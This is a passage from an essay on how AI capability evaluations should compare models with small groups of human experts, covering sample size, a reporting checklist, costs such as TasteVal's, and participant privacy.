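Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six tests. The model scored higher than the experts on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The human scores make the results much easier to interpret, but the comparison on the virology test is unfair to the humans because they had to identify every correct answer, while the model only had to pick one from a list. Published human scores can save the cost of a new baseline only when people and models took the same test.

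Three reports are a small sample too, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed. All three reviewers had helped write the standard, although they explained their judgments and invited the companies to dispute them. The reports also predate the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so their counts may not describe current practice.

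*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing how many experts are enough. The team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a checklist. Under the checklist, researchers justify their sample size, with a power analysis or in another way, and report the effects that the study could detect. They also report which humans served as the reference, under what conditions, and how they made the comparison with the model fair. They should write the analysis plan before they run the evaluation.

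This checklist is a proposal for experts to refine, and few evaluators may follow it. Ghosh and colleagues built a public tool that gathers evaluation results automatically, but they left decisions made before a run, such as advance plans, to separate registration systems. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the information that the tool does check for.

### A reporting list

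A comparison with a small number of experts could include all of the following in a page or two:

- the population that the experts are meant to represent, how the researchers recruited them, and how many declined or dropped out
- the number of people, the number of human attempts, and how many attempts each person made
- every individual human score or time, including failed attempts, labelled by task and by an anonymous code for each person
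- the time, tools, pay and instructions that people had, and any differences from the agents' conditions
- the human statistic and any non-inferiority margin, with the date on which the researchers fixed them
- an interval that includes the human sampling error, and whether the claim covers only these tasks or similar ones too
- the smallest difference that the study could detect, and the expert spread assumed in calculating it
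- the cost of a task and of a human attempt, which helps others plan their own studies

Individual scores are the most valuable results to report. Readers can use them to calculate how much the experts vary, replace the best score with the mean, and check how much the conclusion depends on one person. They can also pool the scores with those from other studies, which would gradually make it possible to estimate the variation before a new study begins.

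### Cost and privacy

Most of the list costs almost nothing once the study is over, since *TasteVal*'s individual human results would fit in a table of 24 rows. The better designs described above also cost no more than the one they replace. Expense is a fair objection to demanding ten experts on every task. At *TasteVal*'s prices, ten on each of eight tasks would cost $730,000.

Shorter tasks also save money. An eight-hour attempt at $119 an hour costs $952 in wages, about a tenth of a *TasteVal* attempt. If a task still costs $3,570 to build and the two SDs are equal, the best number of experts per task rises to two. But an eight-hour task can't show how people and agents compare over a week or more, when people have time to learn from failed experiments. A developer who needs long tasks and can afford only a few experts can still publish the comparison with a wide interval and a modest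 claim.

Privacy is a more difficult objection, because detailed reporting makes the members of a small group easier to identify. If a paper lists a participant's former employer, speciality and score, colleagues may work out who it was. A poor result could embarrass someone who took the job as a favour or for a few thousand dollars. Strong researchers might then refuse to take part, which would shrink and bias the sample.

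Much of this risk comes from attaching personal details to scores, and the calculations don't need those details. A report can describe qualifications for the group as a whole and list the scores separately under arbitrary codes. Researchers should explain this to participants and get their consent before the study starts. Ghosh and colleagues include consent and privacy among the safeguards a report should describe.

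In a very small field, even a coded score may identify someone, especially if participants know who worked on which task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a procedure for security-sensitive information that could help. The developer leaves the information out of the public report, shows it to an independent third party, and publishes that party's statement about it. For human scores, the third party could check the individual results and confirm the expert spread, the number of people and the interval. Readers could not try other analyses, but they would still know how much the comparison depended on who was recruited.
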